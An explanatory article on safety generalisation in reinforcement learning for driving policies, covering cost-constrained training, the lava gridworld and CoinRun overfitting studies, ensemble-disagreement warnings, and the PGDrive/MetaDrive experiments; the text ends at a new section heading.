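# Safety generalisation in reinforcement learning for driving: why policies trained on few scenes crash more on unseen ones

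## How the safety of a driving policy is measured on roads it has not seen

Safety generalisation is the degree to which a self-driving program that seldom crashes on the roads it was trained on also seldom crashes on new roads. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) coined the term in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, after programs trained on a limited number of roads in their driving simulator, PGDrive, crashed often on others. Researchers study the problem almost entirely in simulation because testing a half-trained car in real traffic would be too dangerous.

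### Learning to drive from a reward

A scene consists of a road layout, its traffic and obstacles, and a start and a destination. One example is a 300-metre route with a broken-down van in the right-hand lane and a roundabout beyond it. A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what the car observes (distances to nearby objects, its own speed and heading, the direction of the destination) into steering, throttle and braking. One drive through the scene is an episode. At every time step the simulator gives a reward, a number the designer has chosen to reflect good driving. In this example, the reward is one point per metre of progress plus a small bonus for speed. Training repeats the drive many times and adjusts the network to increase the total reward per episode.

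The driving experiments mostly use two algorithms to adjust the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from drives made by the current version of the policy, and keeps each change to the policy small. SAC (soft actor-critic) stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, with an extra incentive to keep the car's actions varied. Reusing experience helps SAC learn more than PPO from the same amount of simulated driving, as Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) found in *MetaDrive*, a paper on a later simulator from the same group.

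### Cost and the cost limit

That reward has no term for the van. Safety researchers therefore count unsafe events in a separate tally, called the cost. In the example, each crash adds 1 to the cost and the car then drives on, so there can be several crashes in one episode. The episode cost C is the total over the episode. The cost limit d is the highest average episode cost that the designer will accept.

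A task with both tallies is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the car, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and the limit d. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

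maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the total reward of an episode and E stands for the average over the episodes that π produces. (Theoretical papers usually shrink later rewards and costs by a discount factor; experimenters mostly report plain sums.) Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the common standard for safety work, and it has stuck. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, still describe a limit on expected cost as the most widely adopted formulation. Readers who go on to the literature should know that the abbreviation CMDP also stands for "contextual" Markov decision process, which is a different thing.

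Limiting the average cost is a fairly weak guarantee. With d = 1, the limit allows a policy that hits something once on every drive, and also one that drives cleanly nine times out of ten and incurs a cost of 10 on the tenth. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes stricter, instantaneous constraints, such as a minimum distance to other cars at every time step. These are hard for learning algorithms to handle, and engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that overrides the policy.

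The count also depends on how the simulator records collisions. MetaDrive adds 1 for each time step of a collision, so a long scrape along a barrier can add more than a hard impact. The count therefore doesn't measure how severe a crash was. The PGDrive experiments set d at 3 and the MetaDrive experiments set it at 1, values that are reasonable for comparing training methods but would be unacceptable as a standard for real cars.

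### Two ways to train for safety

The simpler way is reward shaping: subtract a fixed penalty w from the reward for each unit of cost, and train on R − wC as if it were ordinary reward. The difficulty lies in choosing w. Suppose that the car in the example could settle into one of three habits, with these invented averages per episode:

| Habit | Reward R | Cost C |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty: squeezes past the van at speed | 330 | 4 |
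| Careful: slows down and leaves room | 310 | 0.5 |
| Parked: never sets off | 0 | 0 |

The hasty habit incurs 3.5 more cost but earns 20 more reward, so it scores higher whenever w is below 20 / 3.5, or about 5.7. With a penalty of 5 the car learns to squeeze past, with a penalty of 6 it learns to slow down, and above 620 it does best by never leaving the kerb. The designer cannot calculate these thresholds before training, because they do not know which habits the car might find or what those habits would earn. Ray and colleagues object to penalties in the reward mainly because too small a penalty teaches unsafe behaviour, too severe a one may teach nothing, and no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty.

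The Lagrangian method lets the designer state the limit and leaves the penalty to the training process. It replaces w with an adjustable weight λ (lambda) and solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[R − λ(C − d)]

The inner minimum does the work. If a policy's average cost is above d, the bracket C − d is positive on average, and a large enough λ can drag the whole expression down without bound. If the average cost is below d, the smallest value comes from λ = 0, which leaves the reward alone. The best policy under this rule is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that keep to the limit. In practice training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and then updating λ:

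λ ← max(0, λ + η(average C − d))

After each batch of drives, the update rule raises the penalty weight λ if the average cost exceeded the limit and lowers it if the cost was under the limit, but never below zero. The small number η sets the size of the step. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the amount of reward that the policy must give up for each unit of cost.

Suppose d = 1, η = 0.1, and the car switches at once to whichever habit currently scores best. At λ = 0, that is the hasty habit. Its cost of 4 is 3 over the limit, so each update adds 0.3 to λ. After twenty updates, λ reaches 6.0 and the car switches to the careful habit. That habit's cost is 0.5 under the limit, so each update now lowers λ by 0.05. After six of these updates, λ is 5.7, just below the threshold, so the car returns to the hasty habit for one round and λ rises to 6.0 again. The cycle of six careful rounds and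 one hasty round then repeats, with an average cost of exactly 1.

Real networks change gradually, but cost and λ can still oscillate throughout training, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They damped the oscillations by making λ respond to how fast the cost was changing as well as to its accumulated excess. A limit on average cost permits the hasty seventh round, and mixing in some hasty driving earns a little more reward than careful driving alone.

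Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO on eight CRAX robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, both with the cost simply subtracted from the reward and with the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the cost's weight. The finished policy stayed under the cost limit in 50% of cases with simple subtraction and in 96% with the Lagrangian method. Both methods reached 88% at the easiest level, so the difference came from the harder ones. The Lagrangian policies were safe but seldom among those that earned the most reward. All of these results come from the tasks on which the policies had trained.

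### Training scenes and test scenes

A policy that has driven past the same parked van ten thousand times may have learned to detect and avoid obstacles, or only to steer left after 80 metres. Both would produce the same driving on that route, so researchers have to test the policy on a road where the van is somewhere else to find out which it learned. They therefore divide their scenes into a training set, on which the policy learns, and a test set, which they use only after training has finished.

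Procedural generation makes it easy to separate training scenes from test scenes. An algorithm assembles road pieces, traffic and obstacles at random. A number called the seed fixes every random choice, so the same seed always yields the same scene. The example in MetaDrive's *Environments* documentation uses seeds 1000 to 1999 for training and seeds 0 to 199 for testing. The two sets share no scenes, and an experimenter can shrink the training set to ten scenes or to one without changing the test set.

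Other areas of machine learning routinely keep test data separate from training data, so an image classifier is tested on pictures it has not seen. Reinforcement learning went without this separation for years. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) noted that the field's most common benchmarks customarily used the same environments for training and testing. The reason is partly historical. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that classical work concerned a learner in one fixed environment, where generalising meant coping with unfamiliar situations in that same environment. Testing on the training environment is sensible when the whole task is, for example, to play one Atari game well.

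Testing policies in the environments they were trained in both encouraged overfitting and hid it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning researchers rarely used the standard remedies for overfitting because these remedies brought no visible benefit when the training and test sets were identical. Driving simulators also offered few roads to set aside for testing. CARLA, one of the best known, had only about ten hand-built towns when PGDrive appeared.

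Safety Gym, a benchmark for safety research built by Ray and colleagues, shuffles the layout of obstacles at the start of every episode so that a robot cannot succeed by memorising one path. But it does not divide the layouts into training and test sets. Because the robot trains on an endless supply of new layouts, the unmodified benchmark cannot measure how a robot trained on only ten would perform on others.

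### The generalisation gap in cost

Once there are two sets of scenes, the natural quantity to compute is the difference between them. For a finished policy π,

gap(π) = average C on test scenes − average C on training scenes

The gap for cost is the average cost on new roads minus the average cost on training roads. Kirk and colleagues subtract in the opposite order for reward, since high reward is good and high cost is bad. If the careful car averages a cost of 0.5 on its training roads and 5 on new ones, its gap is 4.5. With a cost limit of 1, it stays within the limit in training but averages five times the limit in the test.

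A policy can have a small gap between training and test cost and still be unsafe. A car that averages 6 on both sets of roads has a gap of zero but is dangerous on both. If the test roads are easier than the training roads, the gap can be zero or negative even though the policy has learned nothing that transfers to new roads. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. This seems right for safety, because the test cost shows whether the car is acceptable and the gap helps to locate the fault. When the test cost is high, a small gap suggests that the policy never learned to drive safely, while a large gap suggests that it learned to do so only on the training roads.

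Two training runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different policies by chance. Tomilin and colleagues measured how the uncertainty in an average score depends on the number of runs. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean; with three it was ±40%, and with five ±22%. The PGDrive and MetaDrive experiments used five runs, which is enough to detect large differences in cost but perhaps not small ones.

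### Crashes while learning and crashes afterwards

In papers on driving policies, "safe" can mean few crashes during learning, few crashes by the finished policy on its training scenes, or few crashes by the finished policy on new scenes. Safety generalisation concerns the last of these.

Research on safe exploration studies crashes during learning. Ray and colleagues measure them by the cost rate, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of time steps. If the car in the example spends 400 steps on an average episode and has a cost rate of 0.01, it has averaged a cost of 4 per episode while learning. That matters a great deal in a real vehicle but hardly at all in a simulator, which can be reset after a crash. The swings that Stooke and colleagues damped also occur during learning. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) makes this distinction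 in its definitions, which allow the learner to violate constraints freely in simulated training but not in the new task it faces afterwards.

A policy that causes no crashes in training is not necessarily safe afterwards. MetaDrive also reports results for a policy trained with conservative Q-learning, which learned from recordings of human driving. This policy caused no crashes in training because it did not drive. In later tests its average cost was 6.82, with a very wide spread between runs, compared with 1.90 for SAC with the Lagrangian method, which had learned by driving and crashing.

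The Lagrangian method directly influences the finished policy's cost only on its training scenes, because the update of λ uses the average cost from those scenes and no data from the test scenes.

### New scenes of the same kind and of a different kind

"New" can also mean two things. If the generator that built the training roads builds the test roads from different seeds, the scenes are new but of the same kind. They might include another van or another roundabout, but the range of traffic and road surfaces is the same. The training and test scenes then come from the same distribution. If the test scenes fall outside that range, the mismatch is called distribution shift. The car in the example might meet an icy road, or a real junction recorded in a city, after training only on dry, generated roads.

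Poor results on new scenes of the same kind as the training scenes suggest that the policy saw too few examples, and generating more is an obvious thing to try. Under distribution shift, the generator may never produce the conditions the car will face. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the two cases separately and treats unseen tasks of the same kind as the easier one. MetaDrive's documentation proposes a simple way to create distribution shift by training with a wheel friction between 1.0 and 1.4 and testing between 0.6 and 1.0, where the tyres grip less than they did in training.

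## Gridworlds and CoinRun: agents that solve their training levels and reach the lava in new ones

Researchers studied how many training scenes an agent (a program that acts in an environment) needs to earn high reward in new scenes before they studied how many it needs to act safely. They began with small video games, where a level corresponds to a scene in a driving simulator. Even very simple games usually required a thousand or more training levels. In 2019 a group in Oxford turned to safety and counted how often an agent walked into lava on a map it had not seen.

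### How many levels it takes to keep the reward

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect objects in mazes. Their simplest maze is an otherwise empty 9×9 room with five objects. Two are worth +1, two −1, and the fifth, a key worth 0.1, ends the episode. Perfect play earns 2.1, and an agent that hasn't taken the key after 200 steps loses 1. The best agents scored 2.1 on their training mazes whether they trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. On new mazes they averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively.

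The training score was therefore almost useless for predicting the test score. To see how much an agent could memorise, Zhang and colleagues randomly made the reward for each object in each training maze positive or negative, so a diamond might be worth +1 in one maze and −1 in the next. Nothing learned from such mazes can help in a new one. Agents still averaged 2.0 on 1,000 of these training mazes, but −0.1 on new mazes.

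One agent trained on ten mazes spent its whole first episode in a new maze near its starting corner, often walking into walls. It was just as lost in one of its training mazes when it started from an unfamiliar spot. But it coped well when the environment sometimes repeated its previous move instead of making the one it had chosen. Researchers often add this kind of noise to detect memorised routes. Testing with noise on the training levels is therefore a poor substitute for testing on separate levels.

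Cobbe and colleagues measured the same effect in CoinRun, a platform game they built for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it, and the coin is the only source of reward. These are the results for IMPALA, the better of the two main networks they compared:

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
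|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

When trained on 100 levels, the agent solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of the new levels. The gap nearly closed with 16,000 training levels. In a maze game where the agent saw only the area around it, however, the same number still left a gap of almost 12 percentage points.

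Neither study separated harmful failures from harmless ones, which in driving would be the difference between crashing and failing to arrive. In CoinRun, a character scores zero whether it dies or runs out of time, so the unsolved third of levels could be mostly deaths or mostly timeouts.

### Lava on a five-by-five grid

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, counted entering the lava separately from running out of time. The agent moves through a 5×5 grid with some walls, one goal cell and one lava cell. An episode ends with a reward of +1 if the agent reaches the goal, −1 if it enters the lava, or 0 if it does neither within fifty steps. In the Full version, the agent sees the whole map. In the Reveal version, it sees a 3×3 patch and uncovers the rest as it moves, so it may have to search for the goal.

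Kenton and colleagues treat a timeout on a new grid as an acceptable failure and lava as an unacceptable one. A lost robot is useless until someone collects it, but it has done no damage. The reward only partly reflects this judgement. If an agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into the lava, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is higher than the zero for a timeout whenever p is above one half, so a 40% risk of lava scores better than standing still. The lava penalty is the same kind of fixed penalty used in reward shaping, set here at 1.

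The basic agent is a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes in the pixels of the map and outputs a number, Q, for each possible move. Q estimates the total reward the agent will get if it makes that move and then plays as well as it can. Training nudges each estimate towards the reward the move brought plus the highest Q at the next position. After training, the agent always makes the move with the highest Q. A step into lava should have a Q of −1, so an agent with accurate estimates would never choose it if a better move existed.

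Plain DQN played near-optimally on 1,000 training grids but still walked into lava on some new ones. The paper shows the rates only in a chart, where they appear to be at most about a tenth of test grids. That is a lot for such a small world, which has only 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place an agent, a goal and a lava cell, ignoring walls.

Hidden lava doesn't seem to explain the catastrophes. Agents solved more new grids in Full than in Reveal, but the rate of catastrophes was similar in both. The agent moves one cell at a time, so even a 3×3 view shows the lava before the fatal step. Its network still gave that step the highest value.

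The type of network may explain part of the failure. Kenton and colleagues used fully connected layers, which have to learn to recognise lava separately in each part of the grid. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere on the map. When Zhang and colleagues trained both types on 1,000 mazes, the fully connected agents averaged 1.6 on new mazes and the convolutional agents averaged 2.0. A better-suited network might have needed fewer grids to learn to recognise lava, but CoinRun's agents were convolutional and also overfitted.

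### Nine networks and a blocker

Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately, here nine DQNs with different random starting weights. At each step, the agent averages the nine Q values for each move and takes the move with the highest average.

In an invented example, lava lies to the left of the agent. Eight networks assign a value of −0.8 to going left and 0.3 to going up, while the ninth assigns 0.9 and 0.4. The ninth network alone would send the agent into the lava, but the averages are −0.61 for left and 0.31 for up, so the ensemble goes up. The paper shows a real case in which one of the nine networks gave the fatal move the highest value and the average did not. Averaging helps only when the networks make different errors, so it does not correct an error that all nine have learned from the same grids.

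The other remedy is a blocker, a separate classifier that estimates the probability that a move leads immediately to catastrophe. It learns from the moves the agent made in training, each labelled by whether it ended in lava. On a new grid, the blocker first checks the agent's preferred move. If the estimated probability is above 50%, the agent tries its next-best move, and repeats this until one passes. If no move passes, the episode ends.

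Agents with the ensemble, the blocker or both had fewer catastrophes on new grids than plain DQN, including when there were few training grids, but none avoided catastrophes entirely. OATML, the Oxford machine learning group behind the study, reports in a blog post that the modifications did not reduce the share of grids solved. In the workshop paper, however, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new grids than plain DQN when there were more than 100 training grids.

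Kenton and colleagues suspect false alarms, in which the blocker mistakes safe moves for dangerous ones, forcing detours and sometimes ending the episode. A 5% chance of a false alarm on each move would disturb about a quarter of all six-move routes. With very few training grids, false alarms may make little difference, because the plain agent would have failed on many grids anyway. Kenton and colleagues argue that avoiding catastrophes matters much more than solving most grids. For a car that seems right up to a point, but a blocker that rejected every move would have a perfect safety record and the car would never move.

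The blocker learned from the same grids as the agent, so it can also fail to recognise lava in an arrangement that is new to both.

### A jump that takes five steps to land

The full version of *Generalizing from a few environments* (2019) also tested agents in CoinRun, with 10, 25, 50 or 200 training levels. These sets are small, given that agents had overfitted in CoinRun even with a thousand levels. For each set, the experimenters trained five agents with PPO and combined them into an ensemble. This time the ensemble did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels.

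The experimenters favour an explanation based on the delay between an action and its harm. In the gridworlds, a single step can put the agent straight into the lava. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to come down, and the character can't change its landing point in mid-air, so the fatal decision comes while it is still on solid ground and nothing in the picture looks wrong. To avoid that decision on a new level, the agent must have learned which combinations of speed, take-off point and gap end in lava several steps later. Ten levels contain only a few such combinations, and many accidental details, such as the background colour, would predict the outcome in those levels equally well.

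A blocker like the one used on the grid also fails when the catastrophe is delayed. Its labels mark the last action before the catastrophe, which in a failed jump is a mid-air button press that makes no difference. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the blocker can't help with an action that makes a catastrophe inevitable many steps in advance. Moving the label back to the take-off would require a way to identify which earlier action was fatal.

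OATML also suspects that ensembles can fail in CoinRun because they combine their agents' preferences afresh at every step. Two agents may each have a sound way across a gap, one with a short hop from well back and the other with a long run-up and a late jump. The combined controller can follow one agent for a moment and then the other, and arrive at the edge with the wrong speed for either jump. This does no harm on the grid, where only the agent's position carries over from one move to the next, but in CoinRun the character also has momentum.

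Both explanations are conjectures, and the support for them is indirect. A cleaner test would keep the levels the same and vary only the time between the mistake and the harm.

### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble that can't steer around danger might still warn a human to take over. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value function, a network that estimates how much future reward to expect from the current situation. If five agents all estimate 5, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is zero. If they estimate 9, 8, 5, 2 and 1, the mean is still 5 but the standard deviation is about 3.2. A wide spread suggests epistemic uncertainty, meaning the agents have seen too little of this kind of situation for training to bring their estimates together.

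The experimenters combined the mean and the standard deviation into an alarm score, ran the agents on 1,000 new levels, and measured what share of catastrophes the score predicted at each rate of false alarms. With 10 training levels and a catastrophe one step away, adding the standard deviation improved prediction over the mean alone. It helped less for catastrophes ten steps away, and less again when the agents had trained on 200 levels. Ten-step prediction was much harder in general, which OATML takes as support for the delay hypothesis.

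Disagreement was most useful one step before the catastrophe, but a bad jump takes about five steps to land. By then the character is already in the air, and a supervisor can't prevent the catastrophe.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) found a similar limit in an ensemble of three networks that predict what will happen when a robot pushes a block. When predicting one step ahead under familiar conditions, the networks disagreed more where their predictions were worse (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect ordering). The correlation fell to near chance over the longer predicted sequences that a planner relies on. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its normal size, while disagreement fell by about a quarter. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change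 in friction did.

According to Khan and Šiljak, the three networks kept agreeing because they all largely ignored how the block responded to a push, so none of them detected that the response had changed. Adding more networks of the same design would not help. The result suggests that a car trained on dry asphalt might get no warning on an icy road, where it most needs one.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. Disagreement among five networks tracked prediction error well in situations that a competent policy visits, with a correlation of 0.678. Under random actions, the correlation was 0.027, too low to be useful.

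In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. An expert agent took over whenever the first agent was uncertain which action to take. This worked better than no help, but calling the expert at random moments worked significantly better still. The uncertainty mostly appeared at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already run past the coin. It seems the agent's network never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough. More varied training prevented the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect it wherever it was.

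*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports a better result, using a monitor that raises an alarm only when a robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are unusually uncertain. The monitor predicted 91% of failures. Using either sign alone gave earlier alarms but more false ones. So warnings can work, but the evidence doesn't support relying on ensemble disagreement alone, especially when the physics has changed.

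### From lava to traffic

The grid experiment is useful for driving because its task is easy. The lava always looks the same and never moves, and the test grids come from the same generator as the training grids. If an agent with near-perfect performance in training still walks into lava on new grids, a clean record on training roads isn't enough evidence that a car will avoid familiar dangers elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show how many roads a car needs to train on, because the number of training levels required varied widely even between simple games, and it depends on the network and on what the generator varies.

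In driving, as in CoinRun, a mistake can cause harm several decisions later, and the delay can be longer. A car at 108 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes fifty in that time, compared with about five during a CoinRun jump. If a stationary queue comes into view 60 metres ahead, braking alone can't prevent a collision. The mistake was approaching at that speed while the road ahead looked clear. Unlike the CoinRun character in mid-air, the car can still swerve or hit the queue more slowly.

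Other features of driving have no counterpart in these games. Other drivers can brake suddenly or pull out, partly in response to the car, which lava can't do. A single drive can include several crashes, while each grid allows at most one catastrophe. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is a hazard, whereas a timeout on a grid is harmless.

That last difference limits what a car can do when its networks disagree. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), the agent follows an ensemble of networks when they agree and otherwise explores until they agree again, which suits a maze but hardly a busy junction. After training on 200 levels, it solved 83% of new levels in Maze and 74% in Heist. Both games belong to Procgen, a suite of sixteen generated games that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced after CoinRun.

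Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, a paper that shares two authors with the lava study, took ensembles into driving and replaced exploration with caution. Each network in their ensemble learned from recordings of expert drivers and scores a whole planned path by how likely an expert would be to drive it. One version of the planner then picks

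the path y that maximises min over k of log q_k(y | x)

where x is what the car observes and q_k is the likelihood according to network k. A path is thus only as good as its worst score. If one network rates a swerve to the left highly and another rates it as something no expert would do, the swerve loses to a path that all of them find tolerable. Scoring complete paths also avoids the step-by-step mixing that may have spoiled the jumps in CoinRun.

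A wide spread in the scores also serves as a warning, and the car can then ask a human driver for help. Filos and colleagues tested the method on driving scenes chosen to be unlike the training data, where it did better than the planners they compared it with. They say it can detect and recover from some distribution shifts. The networks learned by imitating experts rather than from reward, so the result does not show how often a car trained by trial and error will crash on new roads.

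## The PGDrive and MetaDrive experiments: low cost in training, high cost on new roads

Repeating the lava experiment with a car requires hundreds of roads, each with its own junctions and traffic, and a way to keep some of them out of training. Li and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the technology company SenseTime built PGDrive in 2020 to supply those roads. They trained policies on sets of one to 1,000 roads, then tested every policy on the same 200 new roads.

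### How PGDrive builds a road

PGDrive builds its maps from seven types of road block: straights, curves, ramps (entry or exit lanes), forks (where lanes split off or merge), roundabouts, T-intersections and four-way intersections. Each type has its own parameters, such as the length of a straight or the radius of a roundabout, and the generator picks their values at random within fixed bounds. For the experiments, Li and colleagues kept every road at three lanes of 3.5 metres, so the maps differed mainly in the shape and order of their blocks.

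Blocks join at sockets, which are usually short stretches of straight road. A T-intersection has three sockets and a roundabout has four. To add a block, the generator rotates it until one of its sockets lines up with a free socket on the existing road.

Random assembly can produce impossible maps, for instance when a long curve bends back across an earlier stretch. An algorithm called Block Incremental Generation prevents this. It works as follows:

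1. If the map has the required number of blocks, stop.
2. Otherwise, create a block of random type with random parameters and attach it to a socket of the previous block.
3. If the new block overlaps the existing road, discard it and try another, up to T attempts.
4. If it fits, keep it and return to step 1 for the next block.
5. If all T attempts fail, remove the previous block as well and try a different one in its place.

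Suppose a three-block map starts with a straight, followed by a tight curve that turns back towards it. Every candidate for the third block might then overlap the straight. After T failures, the algorithm replaces the curve, perhaps with a roundabout, and continues. When it gets stuck, it usually removes only a block or two and rarely has to restart the map.

The simulator then scatters traffic vehicles over the map and gives each one a random type, target speed, destination and driving style (aggressive or conservative). A map has about ten of them at the default density. They follow the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its target speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. In the default mode of MetaDrive, the later simulator, the traffic vehicles stand still until the learning car comes close, so that it meets them.

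These drivers are predictable. They don't get distracted or misjudge gaps, except as far as the formula allows. There were also no pedestrians or traffic lights, both of which Li and colleagues named in the MetaDrive paper as possible additions. (The current simulator does record collisions with people.) A policy that drives well here has therefore passed a fairly narrow test, and pedestrians can't explain the crashes of one that drives badly.

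Seeds 0 to 199 produce the test roads, and higher seeds produce the training roads. PGDrive's documentation also sets aside seeds 200 to 999 as a validation set, so that experimenters can compare settings without looking at the test roads.

### What the car observes

The title of the PGDrive paper speaks of end-to-end driving, which may suggest a network that turns camera images into steering. The simulator can produce such images, but the policies in these experiments did not use them. Ten times a second, the policy received a list of numbers:

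- 240 distances to the nearest object in different directions, up to 50 metres, in imitation of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser beams);
- the car's own steering, heading and speed, and its distance from the left and right edges of the road;
- the relative position of the next block's socket and the car's heading relative to the lane it is in, which together serve as navigation;
- the relative positions and headings of the four nearest vehicles.

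The policy produced two numbers between −1 and 1. One set the steering, up to 40 degrees either way, and the other set the throttle or brake.

"End-to-end" here means that one network replaces the planning and control parts of a driving system, while the simulator handles most of the perception. If the car hits a van on a new road, the cause isn't a failure to recognise the van in the rain, so the experiment is a cleaner study of decisions. But the results don't show how a camera-based system would perform, because it has further ways to fail on an unfamiliar road.

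These simplified sensors can miss small objects at a distance. If the 240 beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 1.5 degrees apart, leaving a gap of 1.3 metres at the maximum range. A traffic cone 40 centimetres wide can sit between two beams until the car is about 15 metres away, and at 60 km/h the car covers that distance in under a second. Some crashes may be hard for any policy to avoid at speed. But this would raise the cost on both training and test roads, so it can't explain a gap between them.

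### From one training road to a thousand

In the first experiment, on general driving, Li and colleagues made seven training sets, ranging from one scene to 1,000. They trained a separate policy on each set with PPO and another with SAC, and ran each combination five times. An episode ended when the car reached its destination, crashed into another vehicle, left the road or ran out of time.

The main measure was the success rate, the share of episodes in which the car reached its destination. Total reward would have been a poor measure, because longer roads yield more of it. The MetaDrive paper, which repeats the experiment, adds a crash rate and a "traffic rule violation" rate, which counts only driving off the road.

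A policy trained on one road soon succeeded on most of its training drives, but its success rate on the 200 test roads stayed low. Test performance improved with each larger training set, and according to Li and colleagues, it could match training performance with more than 40 training roads. SAC showed the same pattern with steadier training. In the MetaDrive version, crashes and departures from the road also became much rarer on new roads as the training set grew. Both papers present these results as curves, so the overall pattern is clearer than the exact rates.

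Every PPO policy had the same training limit of 10 million steps, or about 278 hours of simulated driving at ten steps a second, so the improvement did not come from more practice. With one training road, a policy spent all of that time on the same few hundred metres. The policy trained on 1,000 roads drove best on unseen roads, although it had only about 17 minutes on each training road.

Forty is a surprisingly small number beside the 16,000 levels that CoinRun needed. The compact observations probably help, since a driving policy doesn't have to learn from pixels what an obstacle looks like. The construction of the maps matters too. In the MetaDrive version, each road had three blocks, so a single training road could contain at most three of the seven block types. A car trained on a stretch with a curve and a ramp would meet its first roundabout in the test. Forty such roads contain 120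 blocks, or about 17 of each type if all are equally likely. Part of the gain between one road and forty is therefore simply that the car has seen every kind of block. (Other experiments in the two papers vary the traffic density and the mix of blocks.)

The gap in success rate roughly closed at 40 training roads, but this was in one simulator with light traffic and no obstacles. The result doesn't show that training on 40 roads is enough to make a car safe.

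### Scattered obstacles and a car that drives on

A success rate counts a crash, a slide off the road and a timeout equally as failures. Li and colleagues scattered static and movable obstacles over the roads, so that the car often had to change lanes or brake hard. To measure safety separately, they now added 1 to the cost for each crash with an obstacle or another vehicle and let the episode continue.

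Letting the car drive on after a crash changes how much reward it loses by crashing. In the general experiment, the reward was about one point per metre of progress, with small terms for speed and smooth steering, plus 20 for arriving, minus 10 for a crash and minus 5 for leaving the road. Suppose the car has 300 metres to go at 15 metres per second, and can either wait one second for a gap or push through and hit something. PPO discounted later rewards by 1% per step, which makes the rest of the drive worth about 133 points. Waiting one second, or ten steps, reduces that by about 13 points, almost a tenth.

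Under the original rules, crashing would lose the whole 133 and incur the penalty of 10, so waiting is clearly better. If the car can drive on after the crash, it loses only the 10, and crashing becomes slightly better than waiting. The example optimistically assumes that the collision hardly slows the car. Once a crash no longer ends the drive, nearly all of the caution has to come from how the training method treats the cost.

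The experiment compared two such methods, both built on PPO. Reward shaping used a fixed penalty for crashes, as in the original reward, and the Lagrangian method used a cost limit d of 3.

For the Lagrangian version, Li and colleagues added a network called a cost critic to PPO. PPO uses its value function to estimate whether an action brought more or less reward than expected, and the cost critic does the same for crashes. If the critic predicts 1.2 crashes in the rest of the drive and a swerve leads to 2.2, the swerve has a cost advantage of +1, which here means it was worse than expected. Training then makes actions more likely if they brought extra reward and less likely if they brought extra cost, and the penalty weight λ sets the balance between the two. Each round, the method updates λ and then the policy.

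With few training scenes, both reward shaping and the Lagrangian method reached a low cost on the training roads but a high cost on the test roads. As the number of training scenes grew, the test cost of both methods fell and moved closer to the training cost. The Lagrangian method's test cost was around 50% lower than that of reward shaping.

Half is a large reduction, but it still left the policies overfitted, since the limit of 3 applied only to the training roads. If reward shaping averaged 10 crashes on new roads, a reduction by half would leave 5, which is still well over the limit. (These numbers are invented; the paper plots its costs and does not tabulate them.)

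The 50% also depends on the reward-shaping version's fixed penalty, which came from the original reward scheme. In the example above, raising this penalty from 10 to 15 points would make waiting the better choice. A well-chosen penalty might have narrowed the gap between the two methods, though finding one takes trial and error.

A more awkward problem is that the plots for the safety experiment show only cost. Li and colleagues left out the success rate because, they say, it followed the same trend as in the general experiment. That trend is reassuring, because it means that the policies trained on many scenes did not become safe by refusing to drive. But it doesn't settle the comparison between the two methods, because one could have a lower cost at a given number of scenes either by avoiding hazards more skilfully or by covering less road, and readers can't tell which from the published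 curves.

### Six methods on new roads

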